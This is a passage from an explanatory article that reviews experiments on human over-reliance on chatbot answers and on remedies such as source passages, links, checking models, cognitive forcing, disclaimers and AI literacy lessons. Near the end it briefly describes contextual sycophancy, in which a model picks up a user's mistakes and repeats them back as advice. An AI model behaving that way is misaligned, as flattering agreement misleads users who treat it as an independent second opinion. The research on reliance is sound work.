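| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

People who read the two-sided explanation leaned less towards ChatGPT's conclusion, but they were no better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones (d' was almost unchanged). d' was slightly higher with the passages, though chance alone would typically shift the difference between two of these values by about 0.25.

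Compared with the passages, the one-sided explanation raised people's accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 points when ChatGPT was wrong. The explanation therefore leads to higher overall accuracy than the passages if ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. People were also faster with the explanation, taking 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5.

Passages can let readers check an answer, as Fok and Weld would predict. One giving Torre's rank would have settled that question. But a search can miss evidence the reader needs. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some evidence was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people's accuracy fell too. People who read passages were more confident than those who read only explanations, even when their decisions were wrong.

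Si and colleagues' study was too small to establish their conclusion that adding an explanation to the passages has no benefit. Compared with the passages alone, the combination raised users' accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right (p = 0.07) and lowered it by 11 when ChatGPT was wrong. If those figures are accurate, the combination is better than the passages alone when the model is right more than about 58% of the time. At ChatGPT's actual accuracy, users would be 2 to 4 points more accurate with both than with either alone.

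The passages did not cancel the pull of a wrong explanation, however. People in the combined group still accepted 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts.

### Links that people may not open

Chatbots rarely show users 1,900 words of source text and are more likely to provide links. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of links by adding three to some of Theta's answers. The links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, and all of them led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information.

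When an answer had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Users therefore judged answers better with links than without them, however often the model was right. Their d', a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from −0.33 to 0.15. That is about three times the shift that chance would typically produce if the judgements were independent.

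People's impressions also became more accurate. With links alone, 47.1% wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer and 34.4% after a right one. With an explanation alone, these percentages were nearly equal.

Users agreed with Theta more often when they saw an explanation without links than when they saw links without an explanation. This helped when Theta was right (78.2% agreement compared with 73.4%) and hurt when it was wrong (82.8% compared with 68.2%). The explanation is better overall only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

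These benefits appeared even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered links. Opening a link didn't guarantee that people would reject a wrong answer. They agreed with 63.0% of the wrong answers whose links they opened, compared with 75.8% of those whose links they left closed. The people who opened links may simply have been more careful, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of clicking.

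Links can also affect people who don't open them. Some participants said the presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had none. Either habit would do harm where wrong answers have links as often as right ones, as they did in this experiment.

The results depend on the quality of the links. Theta's links often led to pages that contradicted its wrong answers, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when this happened. Kim and colleagues cite research in which popular search tools often made statements that their sources did not support. If a model's mistake came from an unreliable page, the model might link to that page, and checking it would then reinforce the error.

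### Help from a second model

A second model can check the first one's answer and show the user what it finds. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers. Their checking model split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it to measure confidence.

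On 1,918 sentences, the checking model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. The researchers therefore gave people only those 280 sentences and let the model decide the rest.

They then ran ten experiments to find out which parts of the model's work to show the raters. Search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Also showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people rely on it too much. Combining the model's confident verdicts with the judgements of people who saw only evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

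This resembles the results for Wikipedia passages, but as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that revealed more of the model's opinion made them less accurate. An interface that helps new users may therefore be useless or harmful to experienced ones.

A second model can also point out flaws in the first one's work. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to do this. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also cite experiments in which two models debated each other before a human judge, which helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

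### Making people think first

Some designers change when or how users get an explanation, but not the explanation itself. They call this cognitive forcing because users have to think before accepting the AI's suggestion.

In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, which predates ChatGPT, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and gave figures for carbohydrates and flavour, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestions immediately, while others first had to press a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds.

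The three forcing designs worked about equally well. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, 48% of people's choices followed it with them, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared immediately. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still far below the 49% that people achieved on the same pictures without AI.

But across all the pictures, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain from when it was wrong. By that estimate, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time.

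Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people chose both the best ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, so whether the benefit seems unequal depends on which decision is measured.

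*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures with positive effects, but finds mixed results overall. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

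### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies using advice from GPT-4o. Four hundred people answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing the advice, which is already a form of cognitive forcing.

One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. A third saw it with coloured highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw advice that left out the final answer, so they had to work out what it implied.

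The researchers counted only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. These are the results for the LSAT questions, with d' and c calculated from the published rates:

| Advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
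| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

All three remedies reduced the adoption of wrong advice. Highlighting also considerably reduced the adoption of right advice, so it is better than ordinary advice only if the model is right in fewer than about 56% of its disagreements with the user. Spatharioti and colleagues found that colour-coded highlighting helped people using a search tool, so the effect may depend on the task or on how the highlights work. Highlights based on low probability can mark an unusual choice of word rather than a doubtful fact.

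Of the three remedies, only the disclaimer made users rely more on right advice and less on wrong advice. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which users relied on right advice by the rate at which they relied on wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant improvement in 12 tests of the ratio, which covered the three remedies and several ways of scoring the jar estimates, and it is based on two questions.

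In the jar task, no remedy significantly improved the ratio. Leaving out the final calculation reduced the use of good advice from 91% to 67% and of bad advice from 85% to 57%, counting any move towards the advice as use. People became more reluctant to use the advice but no better at judging it: d', which measures how well they told good advice from bad, was 0.26 without the final calculation and 0.30 with it.

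The disclaimer is easy to put on every answer, but Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. Stronger calls for distrust may backfire. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less reliable over time. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

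### Teaching users about language models

Training could work better than a warning if it taught people when to be suspicious, but a short text does not seem to be enough. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had high-school seniors solve math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Some students first read an explanation of how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text did not significantly reduce this share, but it made students ignore more of the right suggestions.

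Practical teaching may help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But managing the tool well includes asking better questions, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that students rejected more wrong answers.

When a model picks up a user's mistake in conversation and repeats it as advice, the user can't treat its agreement as a second opinion. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this problem in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Participants ranked items with a model's help, and when their errors spread into its replies, both the advice and their final rankings were worse. Training participants in AI and prompt writing made the model less likely to copy wrong rankings directly, but it did not stop the errors from spreading.

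### What the remedies cost

Most of these remedies lead people to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The balance between the two depends on the model. Suppose people check 100 claims with a model that is right 78 times, and behave as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Replacing the one-sided explanation with a two-sided one would lead them to reject about 5 more wrong verdicts and about 11 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

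For every 100 claims, replacing the explanation with passages would prevent about 4 wrong acceptances but also lose about 6 right ones. Ignoring time, the change would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong claim did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as failing to accept a right one. But checking the 100 claims would also take about two and a half hours longer. A doctor checking one dangerous prescription might accept the extra time, while someone settling a trivia bet probably wouldn't.

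Users may also dislike designs that help them. People in the experiment by Bo and colleagues found all three kinds of modified advice less helpful than ordinary advice, and they spent nearly twice as long, relative to their first attempt, on the jar advice that left out the answer. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. However, people did not rate the forcing designs significantly lower on trust or preference, only higher on complexity.

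Adding links to an explanation may help users reject wrong answers and still accept right ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with right answers 1.7 percentage points more often and with wrong answers 5.9 points less often when they saw both than when they saw an explanation alone, although either difference could be due to chance. They rated the justification for right answers 5.99 out of 7 with both, 5.52 with an explanation alone and 4.45 with links alone. Adding links to an explanation also led people to spend about 13 seconds longer on right answers and 23 seconds longer on wrong ones.
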